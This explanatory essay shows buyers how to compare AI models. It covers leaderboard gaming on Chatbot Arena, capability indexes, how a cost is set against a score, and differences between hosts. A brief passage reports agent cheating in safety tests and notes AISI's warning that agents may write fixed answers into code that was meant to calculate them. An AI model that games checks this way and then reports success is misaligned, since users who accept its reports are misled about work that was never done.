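A developer can improve its ranking without changing the training data if it can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents.

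*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some developers tested many unreleased models under false names and could keep the results private. In the three months before it released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions. Google tested 10 in the same period, and the academic laboratories tested none.

Publishing the best of several scores biases the result upward, even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the highest score usually has a positive error. If the standard error is 10 points, the best of two equally good versions will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20.

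To test this in practice, the researchers entered the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the gap between the identical entries is within the margin of error. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that publishes the higher of two such scores benefits from that error. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%, so the benefit is equivalent to a small improvement in quality, even when it moves a model up several places.

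LMArena has a better case on the size of the bias. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had also simulated the effect, but their result depends on how different they assumed the versions were. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Some of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

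Developers can also tune a model to please the voters, which is a more lasting problem. In April 2025 the operators said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference without making this clear. They added Meta's public version and tightened their rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes an experiment in which training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related automatic test, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that the automatic test is not the Arena itself.

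Arena has since changed its rules. By April 2026, under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model tested before release carried a "preliminary" score until it collected enough new votes. Developers listing a model early had to confirm in writing that it was identical to the one they would release, and Arena kept a public list of retired models. Developers could still choose the standing instructions their model received, but a later version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions that option.

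Arena has not adopted the main recommendation of Singh and colleagues, to publish every score permanently. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, and only they see the results. The new rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and with models that differ from the released product, but they do little to stop developers from using the private tests to learn what voters like.

### Why rankings do not survive

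Contamination can change the order of models because it raises some scores more than others. On GSM1k, some models lost 8 points and others none. On the multilingual SWE-bench tasks, removing the leaked fixes reduced Claude Opus 4.7's lead over Qwen 3.6-flash by 6 points. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, some model families looked clearly better than others until every model was given the same practice.

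Buyers cannot correct for inflated scores with a simple rule, such as trusting the strongest models more, because the models that benefit vary by benchmark. On GSM8K, the weaker models had the inflated scores, but on the SWE-bench tasks, the strongest of the three models gained the most from the leak, perhaps because it was better at finding the fix.

Even equal inflation could mislead a buyer who cares about cost. Suppose that two invented models both score 8 points too high, and that checking the results is free:

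| | Cost per attempt | True success rate | True cost per success | Reported success rate | Apparent cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | $1.00 | 80% | $1.25 | 88% | $1.14 |
| Model S | $0.30 | 20% | $1.50 | 28% | $1.07 |

Model R scores higher either way, but S wrongly appears cheaper per success. Eight extra points raise a 20% success rate by two-fifths but an 80% rate by only a tenth, so inflated scores tend to make cheap, weak models look like better value than they are.

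The firm with 10,000 contracts has this problem with all three offers, because it does not know how much each model was trained for the advertised test or whether the questions were in the model's training data. The firm could infer something about performance on its contracts only if the gaps between such scores were large.

### What the remedies cost

Testers can keep their questions secret, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. OpenAI now recommends tests that experts write privately, though it admits that they take a lot of resources. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) notes that original tasks, unlike those taken from public projects, have no public reference solution for a model to learn.

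Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could examine SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public, and Dan and colleagues repaired or removed two-thirds of them. A secret benchmark might contain just as many faults, and no buyer or rival developer could find them. Buyers also have to trust the tester to treat all developers alike. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises such concerns about Chatbot Arena and about the private rankings of Scale AI, which also created GSM1k.

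Testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the company that runs it, so secret questions do not stay completely secret. Zhang and colleagues assumed that providers do not usually train on such requests, but held back some extra problems in case they were wrong. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-weight models reached 95%. Delayed publication lets outsiders check old results, but by then buyers have already relied on them.

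Some testers publish their questions with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. Adding the string takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers look for it and nobody copies the questions without it.

Testers can also replace the questions regularly. LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from programming competitions, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training cutoff. But if a model scored 70% on the spring questions and its rival scores 74% on the autumn ones, the buyer cannot tell whether the rival is better or the questions are easier. The tester would have to run the old models again on the new questions, which is expensive for long tasks. At the costs reported for the engineering benchmark OWE-Bench, one full set of runs with GPT-6 Astra comes to about $49,000.

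Templates are a cheaper way to replace questions. A program could generate the contract question with a new fee each time, so a model couldn't answer correctly just by remembering "$360,000". Zhang and colleagues point out that such variations cover only a small part of the possible problems. A model could learn the method for one template and still fail on a contract with a different structure.

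Tests built from new events protect best against memorized answers, but they take a lot of human work. Writers for LiveBrowseComp had to find obscure recent facts and build multi-step questions from them. Three other people then tried each question, and the researchers dropped it if anyone solved it within 30 minutes. Further reviewers checked that the answer was correct, unique and absent from older sources. The benchmark mainly measures how well a model finds recent facts, which is of little use to a buyer who wants contracts summarized. It also ages quickly, because the researchers have put the questions online, where future models can learn them. Wang and colleagues found that search agents' results often include the kinds of sites that host benchmarks.

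The firm's own contracts avoid several of these problems because they are not public and testing on them measures the work the firm wants done. Before it sends 200 of them to three providers, the firm should check that none will train on them. A later test can use new contracts. The results would help the firm choose, but sellers and other buyers could not verify them without seeing confidential documents.

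## Putting capability and price into one number

A buyer who trusted every benchmark would still have to weigh many scores for each model against one budget. One shortcut is to combine the scores into a single number, called a capability index, and divide it by the price. By this measure, the model with the most points per dollar would be the best value for everyone.

That conclusion depends on three assumptions: one number can sum up capability without relying on arbitrary weights, dividing that number by a price gives a meaningful result, and all buyers value it the same way.

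### How the Intelligence Index is built

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of nine tests. Version 5, which the firm introduced in October 2026, sorts them into four categories that count equally:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Carry out business projects with thousands of files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete tasks across several office applications | 5% |
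| | GDP.pdf | Reason over long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and admit when it does not know | 15% |
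| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% |

Equal weights are as much a choice as any others. In version 4.1, from June 2026, tests of agents counted for 34%, coding and scientific reasoning for 24% each, and general tests for 18%. The heaviest single test, at 20%, was GDPval-AA, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations. By October, five of the nine tests, including GDPval-AA, were gone, and new versions had replaced the other four.

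Artificial Analysis (2026) gave good reasons for this overhaul when it began in September. The best models had saturated a test of scientific reasoning, and newer tests were closer to real work. The firm also raised the weight of private test material to 40%, double that in version 4.1, to make the index harder to game. But changing the tests also changes what a point means. The blogger datamager notes that the top score on the index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although models had improved.

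The changes also affect how much a buyer's work counts in the index. GDP.pdf, the test closest to the work of the firm with the contracts, fell from 10% of the index in September to 5% now. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on that test and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. A lead of that size adds 0.7 index points at the old weight and 0.35 at the new one.

A new version of the index can change whether a model looks worth its price. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, probably based on the index before the September changes, reported that Astra performed about as well as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used fewer tokens but cost 2.5 times as much per token, so it looked like poor value. In the September version, Astra scored 4 points higher than Sol. Astra had already matched Claude Fable 5 at a lower cost on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents.

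Artificial Analysis concedes that its index has limitations, but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". There is a case for this, because the firm tests every model under the same conditions, publishes its methods and the score on each test, and lists the changes in each version. A seller who quotes one favourable score gives buyers none of that information. But even the best available index can depend on weights that another careful tester would set differently.

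### How weights reverse a ranking

Take two invented models, one stronger in coding and the other in knowledge:

| | Coding | Knowledge | Average, equal weights | Average, knowledge at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 80 | 50 | 65 | 62 |
| Model K | 60 | 66 | 63 | 63.6 |

J leads at equal weights, but K leads when knowledge has a weight above about 56%. The scores provide no basis for choosing the weights.

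If J had scored higher in both subjects, no choice of weights could have put K ahead. The weights therefore matter little when one model is clearly stronger, which is common because models tend to rank similarly across benchmarks. Buyers most need help choosing between close rivals with different strengths, and that is also where the weights matter most.

Buyers with different needs can also rate the same model very differently. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, recorded a total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4 in November. The model scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general tests, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. With equal weights, a buyer who needed only coding and science would rate it at 16, while one who needed only knowledge work and general ability would rate it at 36.

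### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory offers a way to combine scores without setting each weight by hand. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to models with this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program estimates all of these values together from models' scores.

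Suppose that model A has taken only an easy benchmark and model B only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A plain average would rate them equal. Model C took both and scored 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, C's capability is 13.9 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 13.9 points below that of the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 27.7 points more difficult, and B is 27.7 points more capable than A.

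A benchmark's slope determines how informative it is. Epoch AI estimates the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but it is less useful for models far above or below that level.

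*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, places every other model relative to those two, and gives a range of plausible values for each. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes reveal little about its capability.

Artificial Analysis also uses item response theory for a separate score, the Progress Index. Its *AI Trends* uses the index to track capability over time and the cost of models at a given capability level. Such a score can stay comparable when the tests change. If every model does badly on a new benchmark, the method gives the benchmark a high difficulty rating instead of lowering the models' scores.

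An index built with item response theory still depends on which tests are included. If Epoch AI added ten coding benchmarks and no others, its index would lean further towards coding. Evaluators can also reintroduce explicit weights. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro using a simpler version of the formula, with the same slope for every question, and gave each of five subjects equal weight. Its results included three mathematics benchmarks but only one abstract reasoning benchmark, so the abstract reasoning benchmark counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. DeepSeek scored at least 96% on each mathematics benchmark and 46% on abstract reasoning. Weighting every benchmark equally would probably have raised its estimated capability.

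The formula also gives each model a single capability value, so it cannot represent a model that is strong in one subject and weak in another. Epoch AI publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and gives the example of a model that might score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes each model by 18 abilities. Such a profile shows a model's strengths and weaknesses, but the buyer still has to decide how much each ability matters. The paper's profiles also cover only text questions, not agents, and are less reliable for the strongest models because the questions are not hard enough.

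Biased scores also remain a problem. Epoch AI takes some of its scores from developers, who may report only favourable ones, though it also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make those models look closer to the leading models than they are.

The estimates can also change when new data arrive, even for models with no new results. datamager built an index from Artificial Analysis' data that freezes each model's score once the score is published. Frozen scores are easier to cite, but any early mistakes remain in them.

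### Where zero lies

If capability did reduce to one agreed number, one model might score 60 and cost $2 per task while another scores 40 and costs $1. The cheaper model looks like better value, at 40 points per dollar against 30. If we subtract 30 from both scores, the models stay in the same order and 20 points apart, but the more expensive model now gets 15 points per dollar and the cheaper one 10. The more expensive model has the higher ratio whenever zero is set above 20 on the original scale.

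Temperature has the same property. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as a day at 10, since in Fahrenheit those days are 68 and 50. Differences in temperature are meaningful on either scale, but ratios are not. To divide capability by price, a buyer needs a scale on which zero means no capability.

Capability indexes have no such zero. Epoch AI calls absolute values of its index "meaningless by themselves" and says that only comparisons between models carry meaning. The Intelligence Index runs from 0 to 100 and looks more like a percentage, but its zero also results from choices. AA-Briefcase rates models by comparing their work, and these ratings have no fixed bottom. Artificial Analysis converts them as follows:

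share of full marks = (rating − 500) ÷ 2,000

The result is limited to between 0 and 1. If the firm had subtracted nothing, every model rated between 500 and 2,000 would gain 3.75 index points, because the test counts for 15% of the index. Their order and the gaps between them would stay the same, but every ratio of points to dollars would change. The AA-Omniscience part of the index also gives 5 points for not guessing, all of which a program would earn by replying "I don't know" to every question.

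The spacing of the scale can also change which model offers more capability per dollar. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If one model scores 150 points and costs $2 and another scores 140 and costs $1, the cheaper model has more points per dollar, 140 against 75. But the 10-point gap corresponds to a time horizon about four times as long. If the horizons are four hours and one hour, the more expensive model offers two hours per dollar and the cheaper model offers one.

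The essay *General capability* argues from such cases that AI capability has no good scale. If the time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. The essay calls current measurements "numerical gestures toward, not readings of, whatever is really going on". This is a sound objection to dividing an index by a price, but it is too pessimistic about ranking models, which requires only their order.

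Successes per dollar on a fixed task are an exception. If a model completes 60 of 100 contracts correctly at $2 each, it delivers 30 correct contracts per $100. A model that completes 40 of 100 correctly at $1 each delivers 40. A count of zero means the buyer received nothing useful, so nobody could reasonably shift the scale by subtracting 30 from both counts. This ratio is the inverse of the cost per success, so it has the same limits, such as leaving out the cost of checking and of errors that nobody notices.

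### "90% of the capability at a sixth of the cost"

The claim that mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship capability at one-sixth of the cost comes from the headline of a September news article by Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*. Such a claim sounds like a measurement, but the percentage depends on where zero lies. Suppose that the flagship scores 60 and the mid-tier model 54:

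| Where zero lies on the original scale | Flagship | Mid-tier model | Mid-tier share of flagship capability | Mid-tier points per dollar, flagship = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 53 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 0.9 |

The mid-tier model has more points per dollar unless the scale's zero point is above 52.8. The headline's advice to consider cheaper models therefore depends less on where zero is set than its percentage does. But a buyer whose work needs a score of 55 gets nothing useful from the mid-tier model at any price.

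The ratio between two published scores also depends on the starting point. On datamager's index, the open-weight Kimi K3 scores 1,846 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,900, so Kimi has 97% of Sol's points. But datamager fixes the scale by setting OpenAI's earlier model o1 at 1,200. Kimi has 92% of Sol's points if only those above o1's score are counted, and 84% if only those above GPT-5's score of 1,571 are counted.

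A buyer can avoid the problem by looking at differences in score. The flagship in the table scores six points higher at six times the price, wherever the index's scale puts zero. Whether six points are worth the extra money depends on what the buyer could do with them, which the index does not measure.

### Traits that buyers value differently

Even a perfect scale would not give every buyer the same ranking, because some traits matter a great deal to one buyer and hardly at all to another. One such trait is how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" for this:

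hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort in October 2026. It reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at the same setting in November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

The most accurate models are not the ones that guess least. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score by adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. Fable scored 46 and Carbon scored 54. These figures imply that Fable gave about 68 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Carbon about 59 right and 5 wrong. They declined the other questions or answered them partially.

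So Fable's nine extra right answers come with about 17 extra wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the value of a right one. A programmer who tests every suggestion automatically loses little from a wrong one and might prefer Fable. The firm with the contracts could lose far more from an invented liability limit than it gains from a correct one, so it would prefer Carbon.

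When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, it wrote that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming. Its Intelligence Index still has to use the same weights for everyone, and it gives accuracy twice the weight of not guessing.

Developers can change how often a model guesses without making it much more knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly, down from 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly. A programmer might find the new model barely better at recalling facts, but the improvement is large for a buyer who cannot check the answers.

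Buyers also differ in how much they should worry about cheating. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published results for AI agents across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These are safety tests, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary work, but differences this large are probably meaningful.

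The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that cheating can mislead users when success is hard to verify. An agent might, for example, write fixed answers into code that was supposed to calculate them. Companies that accept an agent's report without checking it should be much more cautious than a company with its own hidden tests, which would catch many of these shortcuts and might still choose Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 95% of the tasks in the repaired programming benchmark.

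Models rank differently on cheating than on guessing when they don't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's comparison but guessed on well over half of the questions it could not answer. Averaging the two rates would hide this difference, which buyers need to know about.

Speed is another example. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on its index and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46, but Opus took 6.4 minutes to write its output for an average index task, while Gemini took 1.6 minutes. Anyone who needs an answer at once can't wait the extra five minutes for Opus.

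### The price of a fixed score

One can fix a score and find the lowest price of reaching it, instead of dividing the score by a price. In March 2025, Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. It chose milestones, such as GPT-4's score on a set of difficult science questions, and recorded the cheapest model that had reached each one at a given date. It then fitted a trend to the prices.

GPT-4 scored 33% on the science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12, about 310 times less. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score on these questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the performance milestones, the yearly fall in price ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

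The steepest trends are based on little data. The cheapest model to match GPT-4o on the science questions cost $7.50 in May 2024 and $0.12 in December. The trend through the four models in that series is a nearly 900-fold fall in price per year, but it covers only seven months. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

This method needs no zero point, because stretching or shifting the scale does not change which models reach the milestone. However, the result depends on the benchmark. Phi 4 easily beat GPT-4 on the science questions, but it is not among the models that matched GPT-4 on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The cheapest model that matched GPT-4 on MMLU was Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18. A buyer who replaced GPT-4 with Phi 4 might have saved a lot of money or lost something important, depending on the work.

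Token prices can also exaggerate the savings, because a model with cheaper tokens may generate more of them. *The Price of Progress* instead uses the price of running whole benchmarks and reports a 5-fold to 10-fold fall per year, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range. It also cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on a harder set.

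Measured price declines are slowest when model quality is not held constant. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that prices within market tiers halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, or fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Today's mid-tier models are far more capable than those of 2023, so a buyer who stays in the same tier gets much of the progress as better quality and less of it as lower bills.

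All these figures describe price trends, but a buyer choosing between two current models needs a direct comparison. CAISI made one for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It excluded US models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two were close in overall capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on a scale where a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

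Token prices alone could not settle which was cheaper:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

CAISI compared the actual cost of the tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than the other model's. No single percentage describes the difference in cost, even between models of similar overall capability. The comparison also leaves out money spent on failed attempts, so a model that spent a lot on them would look cheaper than it is.

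Which rival a buyer should compare prices with also depends on the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On CAISI's benchmarks, which the agency had chosen in advance and which included private tests, it was closer to the older GPT-5. A buyer who accepted DeepSeek's figures would have compared its price with that of a much stronger model than GPT-5, making it look like a much bigger bargain.

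CAISI, which is part of NIST, has a national interest in the result. When NIST announced an earlier evaluation, it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in cost as well as performance, and quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". The 2026 finding that DeepSeek was usually cheaper is more credible because it goes against that interest.

### The cost-capability frontier

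A buyer can also keep score and cost apart and discard only the models that are plainly worse. The cost-capability frontier consists of the models for which no rival is at least as cheap and as capable and better on one of the two. Artificial Analysis draws it on its charts of score against cost. Its figures for four models from June 2026 show how this differs from a ratio:

| Model | Intelligence Index v4.1 | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
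|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 | 1,100 |

Among these four, every step up in score costs more, so all of them are on the frontier. By points per dollar, DeepSeek is about 60 times better value than Fable, and it would still rank first if points were counted from any baseline below 43.5. Very cheap models tend to rank first on such ratios almost regardless of how good they are. With the frontier, the buyer decides whether each gain is worth the extra price. Moving from DeepSeek to GPT-5.5 costs 95 cents more per task for 11 points, and moving on to Opus costs another 79 cents for one point.

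Shifting or stretching the score scale does not affect the frontier, because the frontier depends only on the order of the scores. New weights or small errors in the scores can affect it by changing that order. If GPT-5.5, which scored one point below Opus 4.8, were really one point above it, Opus would drop off the frontier because it also costs more. A model just behind the frontier is therefore also worth considering.

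The frontier also changes quickly. In September 2026, after the index revision, it consisted of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.AI. DeepSeek, which had stood out in June, was no longer on it. The chart can also include models that are not on sale, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

The method rules out fewer models as the buyer adds more traits. It would normally rule out a model that costs more and scores lower than a rival, but not if that model guesses less. If the buyer also considers cheating and speed, most of the models on a shortlist might remain, and the buyer then has to decide how much each trait is worth.

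### A buyer's own weighted test

Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for law, medicine and finance, and weights each ability by how often the profession's work requires it. The finance index, for example, gives 30% to business knowledge and 30% to longer tasks such as building spreadsheets. This makes it more relevant to an accountant than a general index, but the weights don't reflect how valuable each ability is. A lawyer may rarely need to spot a conflict between two liability clauses, but could lose a client by missing one.

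A buyer can set weights by consequences instead. To avoid favouring a preferred seller, it should fix the weights before seeing the results, as CAISI did with its benchmarks. It should then try other plausible weights. If the same model wins each time, the exact weights do not matter. With the two invented models, a buyer who thinks knowledge should count for between 40% and 50% can choose J, because J wins throughout that range. The winner changes between 50% and 65%, so a buyer with that range has to decide more precisely how much knowledge should count.

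When the work consists of many similar tasks, the buyer can express everything in money. If a correct result is worth *V*, a wrong one costs *L*, an attempt costs *c* and the success rate is *s*, then:

net value per task = s × V − (1 − s) × L − c

Subtracting the price from a value in dollars leaves no ratio to distort. The calculation can account for guessing and cheating through the cost of errors, and it can include delay as a separate cost.

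Suppose again that Offer A gets 95% of the contracts right at 21 cents each and Offer C gets 80% right at 2.5 cents each, and that the firm uses the results without checking them. A costs 18.5 cents more per contract and is right 15 percentage points more often, so it is the better choice if the difference to the firm between a correct and an incorrect result, *V* + *L*, exceeds $1.23. For a contract with a liability clause, it almost certainly does. A company that sorts marketing emails might face the same prices and success rates but lose only 20 cents when the model gets an email wrong instead of right, in which case it should choose Offer C.

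## When the same model differs from one host to another

Offer C is an open-weight model that several hosts sell, so the firm could choose the cheapest host. That makes sense only if all the hosts deliver the same thing. They might match in weights (the model's trained parameters), in behaviour (any given answer is as likely from one host as from another), or in service (speed, length limits and reliability). A host can run the published weights and still give worse answers, or give equally good answers too slowly for the buyer's purpose.

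### Rounding the weights

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 gigabytes at four. Hosts that round the weights to fewer bits, which is called quantization, need less hardware and can often charge less.

Suppose that all weights lie between −1 and 1. Eight bits allow 256 values, spaced 1/128 apart, and four bits allow 16 values, spaced 1/8 apart. The model multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds up the results:

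| | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for an input of 2 | 0.337 | 0.336 | 0.375 |
| Weight for an input of 1 | −0.482 | −0.484 | −0.500 |
| Weight for an input of 3 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| Sum | 0.348 | 0.352 | 0.250 |

If this sum were the score of one possible next token and another token scored 0.300, the four-bit version would pick the other token, and the rest of the answer would continue from a different word. Methods used in practice do less damage because they adjust the spacing for small groups of weights and because many rounding errors cancel out.

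A host that serves a model at low precision may be using the weights as the developer released them, rather than cutting costs. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking with four-bit weights.

### Software that changes the answers

Hosts run models with programs called inference engines. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five small and medium-sized models on five engines and a reference program, keeping each model's weights, precision, hardware and prompts the same. One model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

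Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain most of that gap. One penalized repetition, which hurts step-by-step calculation, and the other added an extra token at the start of the prompt. In separate tests, switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the token raised it by 7.4. Anyone who knows about these defaults can correct them.

Other differences are harder to remove. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and fast engines reorder additions to save time. Pape and colleagues found that such optimizations changed scores by up to about 3.5 points in either direction, or about seven answers on a 198-question test. The researchers ran everything on their own machines, so their results don't measure how often such changes occur on commercial hosts.

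Tool use adds another source of errors, and these errors don't save the host money. A chat template arranges instructions, messages and tool descriptions in the format the model learned in training, and a parser turns the model's reply into a request to a tool. If the parser is faulty, a correct request for a web search can reach the customer as ordinary text, and the agent gets no search results. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of the popular engine vLLM, advises Kimi K2 users to get versions with corrected chat templates.

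### One product name, two models

A host can also replace or update a model without telling customers, and intermediaries may send successive requests to different hosts. Researchers who want repeatable results often use open-weight models and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter and found that these precautions were not enough to guarantee repeatable results.

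Some switching between models is disclosed to customers. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* explains how customers can list models in order of preference. If the hosts of the first model are down, limit the customer's requests or refuse to answer, OpenRouter tries the next model on the list.

Even when a fallback model is disclosed, it is hard to say what a score measures. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)" at 60 points and $3.25 per task. Opus 4.8 alone scored 56 points at $1.78. The announcement did not give the share of tasks that Opus had answered. If Opus answered 10% of them at its usual score and cost, Fable alone would score 60.4 points at $3.41 per task. If Opus answered half, Fable alone would score 64 points at $4.72.

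The label is accurate, but the score reflects the mix of the two models used during the test. A buyer whose requests trigger the fallback more often gets results closer to Opus's. Two hosts running identical copies of both models could still sell different products if their rules for switching between the models differ.

### Comparing hosts with a reference

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, users often reported odd benchmark scores. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these cases to wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and those of other hosts. Moonshot published a set of checks called the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which first confirms that a host enforces the required settings, then tests image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. It tests long answers because short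 ones can hide the effects of rounding. A full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

For tool calls, the verifier sends fixed requests to a host and compares its decisions with those of Moonshot's service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version with 2,000 requests, measures agreement with a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × requests where both call a tool ÷ (Moonshot's calls + the host's calls)

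If Moonshot's service calls a tool on 1,000 requests, the host calls one on 900, and 800 of those requests are the same, F1 is (2 × 800) ÷ (1,000 + 900), or 84%.

In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Every call from both was correctly formatted, so checking the format alone would have missed this difference. Moonshot's own Turbo service made 1,984 calls, which suggests that buyers should not expect hosts to match the standard service exactly.

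Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it might benefit if rival hosts looked unreliable. But at least one of them, Baseten, finds the checks useful and used them while developing its Kimi K3 service.

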